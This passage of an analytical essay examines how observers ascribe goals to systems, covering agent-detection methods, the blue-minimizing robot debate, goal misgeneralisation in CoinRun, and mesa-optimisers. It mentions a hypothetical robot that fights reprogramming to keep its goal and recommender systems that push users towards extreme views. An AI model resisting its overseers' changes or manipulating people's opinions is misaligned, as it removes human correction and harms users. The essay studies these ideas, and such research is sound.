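Suppose the cheese was on each side ten times and the mouse erred once on each side. If wanting the cheese is the only goal on the list, *A* is 1/3,990. If the only device on the list is a table that gives an action for each smell, with a separate unknown error rate for each side, *D* is 1/12,100. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 75 per cent. It drops to 43 per cent if the list also includes three goals that have nothing to do with the cheese. If we keep the single goal but replace the table with the rule "turn towards the smell", with one unknown error rate for both sides, *D* is also 1/3,990 and the probability is 50 per cent.

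Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each of the four possible goals was to reach one of the balloons. A device's next move depended on its last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different devices even without errors. The experimenters steered the triangle along various paths and scored each description by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the path. Lower scores are better, and a score lower by 1 means the description made the path about 2.7 times as probable.

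| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Forward, turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

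Most of these results match what people would probably say, though the experimenters did not ask anyone. The triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as it needed still counts as an agent, because a device would have been even less likely to reach such a distant balloon. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only because the agent model for that path allowed the goal to change. With a fixed goal, the agent model scores 92.14 and the device model scores better.

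The method gives the random path a 92 per cent probability of having come from a device. But assigning each of the four moves a probability of ¼ at every step would score 138.6, which is better than either description. The method can't conclude that the path is random because it assumes that every system fits one of those two descriptions.

The choice of lists causes a deeper problem. One natural list of devices contains every possible computer program, with more weight for shorter ones. Some of those programs are planners that will pursue any goal they are given, so anything that can be described as an agent can also be described as a device, with a description longer only by the fixed length of the planner. Penalising slow programs as well may make almost everything look like an agent, because the agent models' planning time is not penalised. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating for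 this, for example by counting the length of each goal twice. They accept that the answer depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases, and call the result a subjective probability.

### Changing what an action does

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but nobody thinks it wants to stop the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Discovering Agents* to criticise methods that consider only what a system actually does. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't qualify, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. They also object that compression is little help in judging a system with very few possible behaviours, since the description of its behaviour is already short.

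This definition suggests a way to test which of the two hypotheses about the mouse is right. The experimenter could rebuild the maze so that turning left leads to the right-hand arm and vice versa, and give the mouse time to learn the new layout. A mouse that wants the cheese will then turn away from the smell, while one that only follows the smell will keep turning towards it.

*Discovering Agents* describes a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The mouse goes the way it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, so the mouse gets it 70 per cent of the time if it chooses right and 30 per cent if it chooses left. If the mouse is an agent, it should switch to choosing left when the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left. It should also switch if the cheese is left alone but the ice is made so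 slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

The same kind of experiment can show what the mouse wants for its own sake. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. It takes experimental results showing how each variable responds to changes in the others, including changes to the rules by which one variable affects another. It produces a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are the goals of those decisions, and which belong to the same agent. They prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds in the best possible way to every change, so the proof does not strictly cover a mouse that makes a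 mistake one time in ten.

A thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with* the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, most systems that learn by trial and error stop learning once their training ends, so the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them, which is close to what Dennett said about the machine that looks up its replies. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their definition under the name "functional agency", which concerns what a system does and not whether it has experiences.

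Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set aside how a machine was created and look for a way to interpret its internal states as beliefs about a decision problem it is solving with incomplete information. Such an interpretation can exist even for a machine with no outputs, whose "actions" then exist only within it.

*Discovering Agents* applies its test to systems that recommend online content. These systems may learn to push people towards extreme views, because people with such views click more predictably. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks, so that changing people's opinions would not increase its reward. But developers usually build such a model from data about how past users behaved. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the data would be different,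 and so would the model and the policy that the system learns. By the test, the system may therefore still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

The number of agents can depend on how much detail the diagram includes. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions guided by a "critic", which tries to predict the reward. A detailed diagram shows them as two agents with different goals, while a coarser one shows a single agent that pursues the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both diagrams accurate.

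### A score for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) identify a more awkward way in which the result depends on the diagram. The algorithm in *Discovering Agents* needs somebody to label some variables as "mechanisms", which set the rules for the others. The same mouse in the same situation counts as an agent if the diagram includes these labels, but not if it leaves them out. The algorithm also gives only a yes-or-no result, whereas on Dennett's view the stance can be more or less useful. MacDermott and colleagues return to prediction and propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

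To calculate it, one takes a utility function *U* and works out how an agent with that utility function would behave at every level of competence. For each level, one uses the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving that much utility on average, so as not to assume anything else about the agent. One then finds which of these policies best predicts the real one, and how much better it does than guessing at random:

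MEG(π, *U*) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the system's real policy, and the maximum is over all model policies π′. The sum is over the system's decisions, at each of which it takes action *d* in situation *s* from *n* available actions. E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. For a single decision, the model policy gives each action a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power (β × the action's expected utility). When β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows the agent more reliably picks the best action.

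A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 (using natural logarithms), and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. A mouse that succeeds 90 per cent of the time scores 0.37, or 0.53 bits, which comes to 10.6 bits over 20 trials. This is the same saving as before, but MEG does not subtract the bits needed to state the goal. A mouse that merely turns towards the smell gets the same score, because it behaves the same way.

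MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling every utility or adding ten to each does not change the score, and that the score is zero when the system can't affect the outcome. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it. They defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident, though they also describe a version that would give the cheese-avoiding mouse a negative score.

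If the observer doesn't know what the system wants, he can look for the utility function that gives the highest score, but he may not find its final goal. Suppose that a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues prove that it will score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week, even if it was built to pursue only next week's goals.

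They tried the method on a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it a square too far upwards. The agent gets +10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. In one experiment, as the share of moves made at random rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the score for the real reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008. The score for the best utility function a neural network could find fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

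Even when 90 per cent of the agent's moves were right, the reward it was pursuing predicted them much worse than an invented one did. This is probably because the model policy makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose a little, while these agents were just as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. A low score for a goal may therefore mean that the system has the goal but errs in a way the observer did not expect.

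In another experiment, the agents made no mistakes, and the goal covered one, two, three or four squares. The scores for the real reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, respectively. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that success is weaker evidence of a goal when success is easier, although the score rose between three squares and four.

The scores for the best utility function the network found stayed between 32 and 36, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if they wanted only those. With a one-square goal, the network's best score was 34.3, below the 37.8 for the real reward. The search can stop too early, so its score is only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

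The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it produces would be pointless. If the observer leaves out the outcome that the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. Calculating the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, which may take too much computation for large systems.

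### A goal for every deterministic policy

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) assumes that the observer knows the system's whole policy, which no observer could know in practice. It then looks for every combination of beliefs and goal that would make this policy optimal.

They represent such a combination as an imaginary environment, which they call a teleo-environment. It responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system may not be able to see. The system's supposed goal is to succeed at least once. The imaginary environment need not resemble the real one, because it represents the beliefs the observer attributes to the system.

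The main result is that every deterministic policy, meaning one that involves no chance, is the single best policy for some teleo-environment. The proof, in the companion paper, part 2, uses an environment in which success becomes permanently impossible as soon as the system does anything other than what it actually does. Dennett's lectern, for example, is ideally rational if it believes that the slightest movement would make success impossible.

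So we cannot identify agents just by checking whether a system's behaviour is the best way to pursue some goal. McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge for tests such as the one in *Agents and Devices*. It does not refute that test, which also considers how long a goal takes to state. As with the jumble of coin flips, a goal that spells out the system's every move takes as long to state as the moves themselves. But the test then depends on how length is measured, and a later section explains why simplicity does not pick out the right reward.

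A policy that involves chance can't be the only best one, because one of the deterministic policies it mixes must do at least as well. It can still be one of the best for a trivial teleo-environment, such as one where success is equally likely whatever the system does. But chance can help a system with a poor memory. For example, a driver may need the second exit on a motorway to get home but be unable to remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gets him home a quarter of the time.

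The framework also shows how an observer should revise the beliefs they ascribe to a system. Suppose a system's first move either succeeds and takes it to place X or fails and takes it to place Y, and the system can't tell which happened. Action A would bring another success in X, while action B would bring a first success in Y. Even if the system ends up in X nine times out of ten, it should choose B, because its choice matters only if it has not yet succeeded.

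An observer could say that the system acts as if it were sure that it was in Y, or that it thinks it is probably in X but does not want a second success. McGregor and colleagues call the way of revising beliefs in the first description value-laden filtering, because it takes account of the evidence and also assumes that the system has not yet reached its goal. Both descriptions predict the same actions, so even the whole policy is not enough to determine what the system believes about its location.

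McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not show which possible ascription is most natural or useful, or for which systems the intentional stance works better than the physical stance. They suspect the answer involves limits on memory and reasoning. The framework also can't distinguish beliefs that are true in exactly the same circumstances. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits and have no opinion on whether the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but a teleo-environment can't represent one belief without the other.

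## When knowing the program should replace talk of goals

Every deterministic policy fits some goal, so an observer can always keep ascribing goals to a system. In 1971 Dennett said that the intentional stance is worth taking when there is reason to think that a system is well designed and when prediction from the design or physical stance looks impractical. A predictor who finds that the design is poor, or that he can work out what the mechanism will do, has lost one of these two reasons for talking about what the system wants.

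### Breakdowns and stupid mistakes

Only the physical stance lets us predict a breakdown, because the design and intentional stances assume that the machine works as designed. A flooded chess computer will not move its queen, even if that is the best move. Dennett allows an exception for a machine built to fail after a certain time, because its failure is part of the design.

An agent can also be irrational without any malfunction. Dennett's example is a psychiatric hospital attendant dealing with a patient who compulsively resists every suggestion. The attendant stops asking what the patient has reason to do and uses what he has learned about how the patient responds, perhaps telling the patient to stand up when he wants him to sit down. Dennett counts this as a kind of design stance. He says something similar about chess players who make illegal moves without noticing. To predict what these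 players will do, one has to stop thinking of it as chess and study how they tend to push pieces of wood around a board.

Dennett does not give up the intentional stance over a single mistake. People still ascribe beliefs to a mouse after tricking it into a stupid belief. But the less a creature can adapt its behaviour, the more they hedge the ascription. A newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees, and people put "believes" in quotation marks when they say it believes the thing is its mother.

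Dennett uses another mouse to illustrate adaptable behaviour. An experimenter uses food to train it to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, then moves the bar an inch farther away. If the training had only linked a stimulus to a set of bodily movements, the mouse would take its four steps and jab its nose into empty air. Dennett assumes that a real mouse will take a fifth step.

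### The robot that shoots at blue

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), a LessWrong post signed "Yvain", describes a robot that can end up firing its laser at empty air. The robot has a camera and a laser mounted on a turret, and its program consists only of the following steps. It moves forward a certain distance, sweeps the camera around, and computes the average red, green and blue values of the pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, it stops, fires the laser at the blue area, and then continues on its way.

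People who watch the robot without knowing the program will conclude that it destroys blue objects. They may guess that it is a surgical robot for killing cancer cells marked with a blue dye, or that the US Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. Either way, they will be tempted to call it a blue-minimiser, a machine whose goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world. They will predict its behaviour well as long as it meets only ordinary objects.

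Alexander then sends the robot into a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. On every visit, the robot fires at the hologram rather than the projector, and the beam passes through without effect. A machine that wanted less blue would destroy the projector. Adding a human-level mind in a side module would not change the robot's behavior, because the program would still control the laser.

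Next, somebody fits a lens over the camera that inverts the colours, so that white looks black and blue looks yellow. The robot does nothing to prevent this, though it would fire at the person if they were wearing blue. It doesn't correct for the lens afterwards either. It fires at yellow things, which now look blue through the lens, and leaves blue things alone.

Alexander concludes that the robot is not minimising anything. He calls it a behaviour-executor, not a utility-maximiser, because it runs a fixed routine and represents no outcome to achieve. If there was a goal, it belonged to the Department of Homeland Security and was lost when the programmers turned it into code. He also rejects the idea that the observers merely picked the wrong goal. They could say that the robot minimises whatever its present visual system represents as blue, except in the case of holograms, but he compares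 this to overfitting, where a curve is drawn through every past data point and is little use for predicting new ones.

Shooting at yellow things through the lens that makes them look blue is, on its own, weak evidence against having the goal of destroying blue things. People act on what they believe, so a marksman who wanted to destroy blue things and did not know about the lens would also shoot at yellow ones. Dennett gives a similar example of a man whom an experimenter has rewarded for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures. If the experimenter shows him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one line look longer than another, he will choose the line that looks longer.

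The hologram is stronger evidence. The marksman might fire at it once, but after a few visits he would learn that firing does nothing. An observer who still says the robot wants less blue has to add that it never learns from its failures.

### Explaining a goal and explaining it away

A commenter whom others in the thread call Richard objected that having a program does not rule out having a goal, any more than being made of atoms does. He thinks goals are like rainbows, which still exist now that science has explained them, and not like kobolds, the goblins of German folklore, which science explained away. He thinks the explanation of goals comes from control theory, the study of systems that keep some quantity at a set value.

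In control-theory terms, the number of blue objects is the robot's controlled variable, zero is the reference value, and the difference between them is the error. The robot fires when the error is above zero, which reduces the error. Its goal is to keep the error at zero. The designers may have a separate goal of their own, such as killing terrorists. If the robot meets blue objects that its laser cannot destroy, it is a control system facing a disturbance it cannot overcome. Richard thinks that asking whether it is still a control system then is like asking whether a table with a broken leg is still a table.

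Richard added that the robot's environment makes it a control system, because shooting at blue objects there destroys them. Alexander answered that the program contains a stimulus, seeing blue, and a response, firing the laser, but nothing that corresponds to the number of blue objects.

Richard replied that Alexander had made the robot as much like a stimulus-response device as he could, and that the difference is clearer in a thermostat. When a thermostat is on a workbench, an experimenter can heat and cool its sensor at will and watch the switch open and close, so it looks like a pure stimulus-response device. Once it controls a room's heating, he can no longer set the sensor's temperature at will, because the thermostat counteracts his changes. If he puts a candle beside it, the sensor stays at the same temperature and the rest of the room gets colder.

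The candle affects the thermostat roughly as the lens affects the robot. It is more reasonable to say that the thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor than that it never controlled anything. Whoever installed it relied on the rest of the room being equally warm. By the same reasoning, the robot controls what its camera registers.

Another commenter guessed that Richard would say this, and that the robot's goal would then be to minimise its *perception* of blue. The commenter doubted that this fitted a program that only scans and shoots. Alexander replied that a robot with that goal would shoot its own camera and never move again. The response to him was that a system need not pursue its goal efficiently.

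Richard's reply refutes the argument that something has no goal because it runs a program. That argument would also deny goals to the chess computer, and Dennett never accepted it. *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*, a thesis on his views, examines how he tried to reconcile mechanistic and intentional explanations. But the reply is less effective against Alexander's main argument, that we predict different behavior from the robot's program than from its supposed goal. Someone who learns the program stops expecting the robot to shoot the projector, whereas learning how rainbows form doesn't change which rainbows we expect to see.

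### What a goal has to survive

Alexander explained his standard with Robot-1, which really does have the goal of killing terrorists. If a hacker tried to reprogram it to make cars, it would do everything it could to stop him, because the change would leave more terrorists alive. For Alexander, a goal stays the same in every context, and a system that has one will defend it against interference.

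The blue-shooting robot would not remove the lens even if it had an arm. Saying that its goal is to follow its program does not help, since it would not fire at somebody who came to change the program. Alexander compares goals and programs like this one to Einstein's and Newton's mechanics, which give the same results in most cases but not in borderline ones.

A system does not have to defend itself against interference to count as having goals. Anybody can unplug a chess computer or replace its program, yet its opponent still does best to assume that it wants checkmate. To resist, it would need beliefs about its own program and about what would happen if the program changed, and an ordinary chess program has no information about either. Alexander himself conceded that the robot has goals by Richard's definition, and restated his thesis as the claim that these goals are not reflective and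 do not hold across contexts.

Persistence across contexts is a better test. One commenter applied it by comparing a smart robot that shoots at blue things with a very dumb robot that minimises blue. If a shot leaves its target as blue as before, the minimiser stops shooting at it, but the shooter keeps firing. Improving the shooter can make it better at telling blue things from things that only look blue. Programming it to shoot at projectors too would not make it a minimiser, because it would only be shooting at some things that aren't blue as well.

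Even so, the test depends on whether the robot is supposed to minimise blue in the world or blue in its camera's input. Others in the thread pointed out that a robot minimising only the blue its camera picks up has no reason to look for blue things, and a clever enough one would disconnect the camera. Wei Dai's variant is a robot that plans ahead but models the world as a grid of coloured cells. It raises a harder version of this problem, which a later section discusses.

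Bennett offers a more general reason to care about persistence. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different things it senses. He finds it unbelievable that a single chemical or physiological explanation would cover all of these behaviours and nothing else. "It wants food" does cover them, so we learn something from it that we don't learn from the chemistry.

The robot doesn't meet this condition. It has only one way of reducing the amount of blue, and one sentence about the camera and the laser describes both that and its shots at holograms and yellow objects.

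### Correcting the goal instead of dropping it

A commenter who drew on Dennett thought that the puzzle disappears once we accept that a goal ascription is only as good as its predictions. The observers predict well until somebody fits the lens, and when their predictions fail, they should correct the ascription. The commenter added that a thing has a function only within some larger system. The robot may have the function of eliminating blue objects within the Department of Homeland Security, but no fact about the robot alone gives it that function.

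This is good advice for a first step, but the corrections may never end. Elsewhere in the thread, several people tried to find a goal that fitted the robot, and each attempt needed another correction. One person proposed that the robot prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. Someone objected that a blue-tinted mirror would make it shoot itself and leave it unable to shoot. That outcome is still consistent with the preference, because a wrecked robot doesn't see blue either.

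But if the camera is indestructible and the laser is not, the robot will still fire at the mirror, and from then on it will see blue without being able to shoot. A preference for seeing blue and *trying* to shoot might explain this, but the robot would fire just as readily if the shot were going to damage its program so that it never tried again. At this point, one participant was inclined to agree that goals could not describe the behaviour.

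We can always make the goal fit the robot's behaviour by defining it as doing whatever the program makes the robot do. Another commenter accepted this, and added that if a bug made the robot miss a blue object every ten days, missing it should count as part of the goal. No behaviour could conflict with such a goal. It is as useless as the lectern's supposed desire to stay where it is, because nobody can state it without already knowing what the robot does.

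The program is short enough that anyone who has it can skip the repairs. They can also use it to predict behaviour that the observers would not have thought to test. One commenter noticed that a robot that checks only the blue value will also fire at white, fuchsia and teal objects, which no one would predict from "it wants less blue". White has 255 of all three colours on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so its blue value is the same as pure blue's. With the inverting lens in place, black objects will look white, so the robot will fire at them too.

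One respondent denied that "this robot is a blue-minimiser" is false. They compared the sentence to choosing the wrong paradigm, the historian Thomas Kuhn's word for the framework within which scientists work. On this view, the observers made a practical mistake that was likely to hinder their search for the truth, but they did not start from a false belief.

Another commenter defended the label as a good short description of everything the robot visibly does, and explained why such descriptions fit machines so well. An engineer wants to kill the dyed cancer cells but finds it hard to build a robot that can tell them from other blue things, so he builds one that zaps everything blue. He has no reason to add code that makes it zap something yellow one time in a million, so the robot behaves like a stupid creature that shares his goal.

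Whether the label "blue-minimiser" is false depends on which situations it covers. If a surgeon means only that the robot will destroy the dyed cells in his operating theatre, which contains no holograms, he is right. He is wrong if he means that it will reduce the amount of blue wherever anyone puts it, because he will expect it to shoot the projector rather than the hologram. Alexander's conclusion is about the wider claim. Much of the disagreement in the thread arises because people don't say which situations they mean.

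### A program that nobody can work through by hand

Anyone can run the robot's program in his head, so it is easy to prefer the program to the robot's supposed goal. Suppose instead that a chess player has the complete code of his opponent, a simple program. The program considers every possible sequence of the next six moves, three by each side, and scores the final positions by counting the pieces. It then makes the move that leaves it best off if each side plays for its own highest score.

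With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences to consider. If the player checked one per second without stopping, he would need about 23 years to work out a single reply. His complete knowledge of the program is therefore almost useless to him during a game. Dennett remarks that anyone is free to refuse the intentional stance towards a chess computer, "and accept its checkmates". The player will do far better to take that stance, by looking for a good move and expecting the program to make it.

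The code can still help the player sometimes. Since he knows that the program looks only six moves ahead, he can offer it a pawn as bait in a trap that closes on the eighth. He predicts that it will take the pawn because it wants to win material and does not know about the trap. He is still taking the intentional stance, but he has learned from the code more exactly what the program believes. If he also finds a bug that makes the program mishandle castling, he can use the design stance for positions where castling matters and the intentional stance for the rest.

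If the rules allowed it, someone playing against a chess program could run a copy of the code on a second computer and see how it replies. He would be using the design stance, with the second computer doing the calculations, and this would be more reliable than guessing. But he would have to run the copy again for each move he was considering. Some chess programs also choose their moves by playing out many random games, so the copy might choose a different move from the original, although he could still predict that both would choose a good one.

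Even a player who predicts the program very well learns little about how it works. Dennett was confident that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He didn't need to know how they arrive at the answer to predict this, so being right would not confirm any theory of how they do it.

A theorist who wants to explain intelligence therefore has to leave the intentional stance even where it predicts well. Dennett says that anyone who explains behaviour by talking of signals or commands inside a system takes out a loan of intelligence, meaning that they assume something is clever enough to understand those signals or commands. To explain intelligence without assuming it, the theorist has to show how parts that understand nothing can do the same job. A chess player who only wants to avoid losing his queen doesn't need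 that explanation.

For prediction, one should drop the intentional stance when one can work out from the mechanism what the system will do, in the time available, and be right at least as often as by asking what it ought to do. Having the code is not enough, and one failed prediction is no reason to drop the stance if a small correction to the ascribed beliefs or goals would fix it. But if each correction soon needs another, one should look for a description of the mechanism. Whether to keep the stance can also depend on the circumstances. The surgeon can treat the robot as a blue-minimiser until somebody brings a projector into the theatre, and the chess player can look for the computer's best move until it breaks down.

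## Whether ascribed goals predict behaviour in new situations

The surgeon can call his robot a blue-minimiser because he uses it only in his operating theatre. But people often ascribe goals for a more ambitious purpose, to predict what a system will do in a new situation. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the intentional stance could support such predictions in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021).

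### Shah's objection

Shah considers a common argument that an AI system will behave in a new way once it is deployed, and that this will lead to human extinction. People who make this argument usually explain the new behaviour by saying that the system will be goal-directed and have the wrong goal. But suppose "goal-directed" means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts what the system does. The stance may have worked in every situation observed so far, but none of those involved human extinction. Shah asks why we should expect it to keep working in a situation where it predicts extinction.

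He accepts the stance as an account of what people mean by agency, but he thinks the argument about risk needs a different basis, such as how the system works internally, trends in what such systems do, or an analysis of their inductive biases. An inductive bias is a training method's tendency to find one kind of solution when several would do equally well.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* replied that a predictor can require an ascription to hold in new situations as well as fit past behaviour. To find one that does, the predictor will want the ascribed beliefs and goals to match the real causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which requires assumptions about the system's architecture and training. The article conceded that the stance alone does not show that AI is dangerous. On this view, facts about the mechanism explain why an ascription generalises, but the stance still defines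 what an agent is.

This reply makes the ascription a stronger claim without adding any evidence for it. If "this system wants X" covers situations nobody has seen, successful predictions in familiar situations support it only if the same causes will operate in the new ones. With people, we have good reason to think they will. A man who ducks when somebody throws a brick may never have faced a brick before, but he is built like everybody else who ducks. We have no such experience with a newly trained machine, so Shah is right that the evidence has to come from its mechanism or its training.

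Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, comes close to putting the author's requirement into the definition of agency. Ward says an AI system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, and also to the extent that it robustly adapts its behaviour to achieve coherent goals in a range of general environments. Ward regards the two criteria as essentially equivalent, but they differ for any system that people meet only in a narrow range of conditions. For example, the surgeon's description of his robot is useful even though the robot does not adapt to holograms.

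### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested what happens when two goals fit the same training. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. They trained a neural network to play by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. The levels varied, so the network could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

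In these levels, "it wants to reach the coin" and "it wants to go right" both predict that the agent will succeed. Most observers would probably choose the first description, because reaching the coin earned the reward. The experimenters then placed the coin at random somewhere the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

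The agent might also have been heading for the wall, so the experimenters built levels with a wall it could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stay at the wall.

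An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so a high success rate does not by itself show that it wants the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later test in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A crude program that only moves right, choosing at random whether to jump, got the coin 55.50 per cent of the time. The trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it.

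Langosco and colleagues ran a similar check by working out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin less often, so they could not rule out that the coin attracted it slightly.

Changing the training levels had a much larger effect. When the experimenters put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of them, the agent became far more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

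An observer who watched the original agent play another thousand levels of the usual kind would have learned nothing about whether it wanted the coin. If he had seen a list of where the coin had been during training, he would at least have known that he couldn't tell.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape, which would have been hard to guess in advance.

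In another maze, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the ratio was reversed in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

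Agents can also simply break down when conditions change, but these didn't. Langosco and colleagues compared the two possibilities in a simple grid, using the calculation from *Agents and Devices*, which gives a lower score to the description that fits better.

| What happens when conditions change | Agent | Device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It goes to the goal's new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | over 99 per cent |
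| It goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | over 99 per cent |
| It has memorised one path and moves at random elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 7 per cent |

To answer Shah's question, we therefore need a reason to expect a system to pursue any goal at all in a new situation, and a further reason to expect it to pursue the one we ascribed. The CoinRun agent appeared to pursue a goal, but most observers would have named the wrong one.

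Even this may be generous, because the calculation soon becomes impractical in complex environments, and Langosco and colleagues carried it out only for the grid. An agent following a fixed routine of running right and jumping over obstacles would also ignore the coin and pass through the wall, so the tested agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it represents the end of the level as something to reach.

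### An objective inside the system

Some researchers define a system's goals by what happens inside it, and treat its behaviour only as evidence of those goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it does no searching itself and was designed by a person who did.

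A training method is an optimiser, since it searches for settings of a neural network that score well. The network it finds may also search through plans. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", and call the objective it uses to choose between plans its mesa-objective. Nobody writes this objective down, and training selects it because it produces good scores.

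"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes a system's mesa-objective, the goal that guides its internal search, from its behavioural objective, the goal it appears to pursue. More exactly, the behavioural objective is the goal that a perfect method of inferring goals from behaviour would recover. Arguably even a brick has a behavioural objective, which is to do whatever it does, just as every deterministic policy fits some goal. Fewer things have a mesa-objective, since most things don't search.

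Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Training rewards it for reaching a door, but an agent with the goal of reaching something red would score just as well. The agent is then put in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red. If it has a planner that scores plans by whether they end at something red, it will work out routes to the red objects, including routes it has never taken. If it has only learned a set of habits, nobody can predict what it will do without knowing those habits.

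The structural definition therefore gives the reason Shah asked for. An optimiser computes its actions from its objective, so we can expect its actions to keep serving that objective when conditions change. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but the brains it produced pursue objectives of their own. As a result, people do things they did not evolve to do, such as building computers, and some decide not to have children.

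The drawback is that somebody has to find the objective. In CoinRun, the critic seemed to record what the agent valued, but the actor chose the moves and behaved differently from what those values suggested. Ascribing a goal on structural grounds therefore requires showing that the objective inside the system determines its actions. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Goal misgeneralisation does not require search, and Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

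A goal-like pattern can also carry over to new situations when nothing inside the system represents it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. The program may contain no representation of a discovered attack, because its search finds each of these moves separately. An opponent can still expect such attacks in positions that have never occurred before, since the same search will run there. This supports the reply to Shah, because the ascription "it likes discovered attacks" generalises even though the code contains no such preference.

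### What a language model wants

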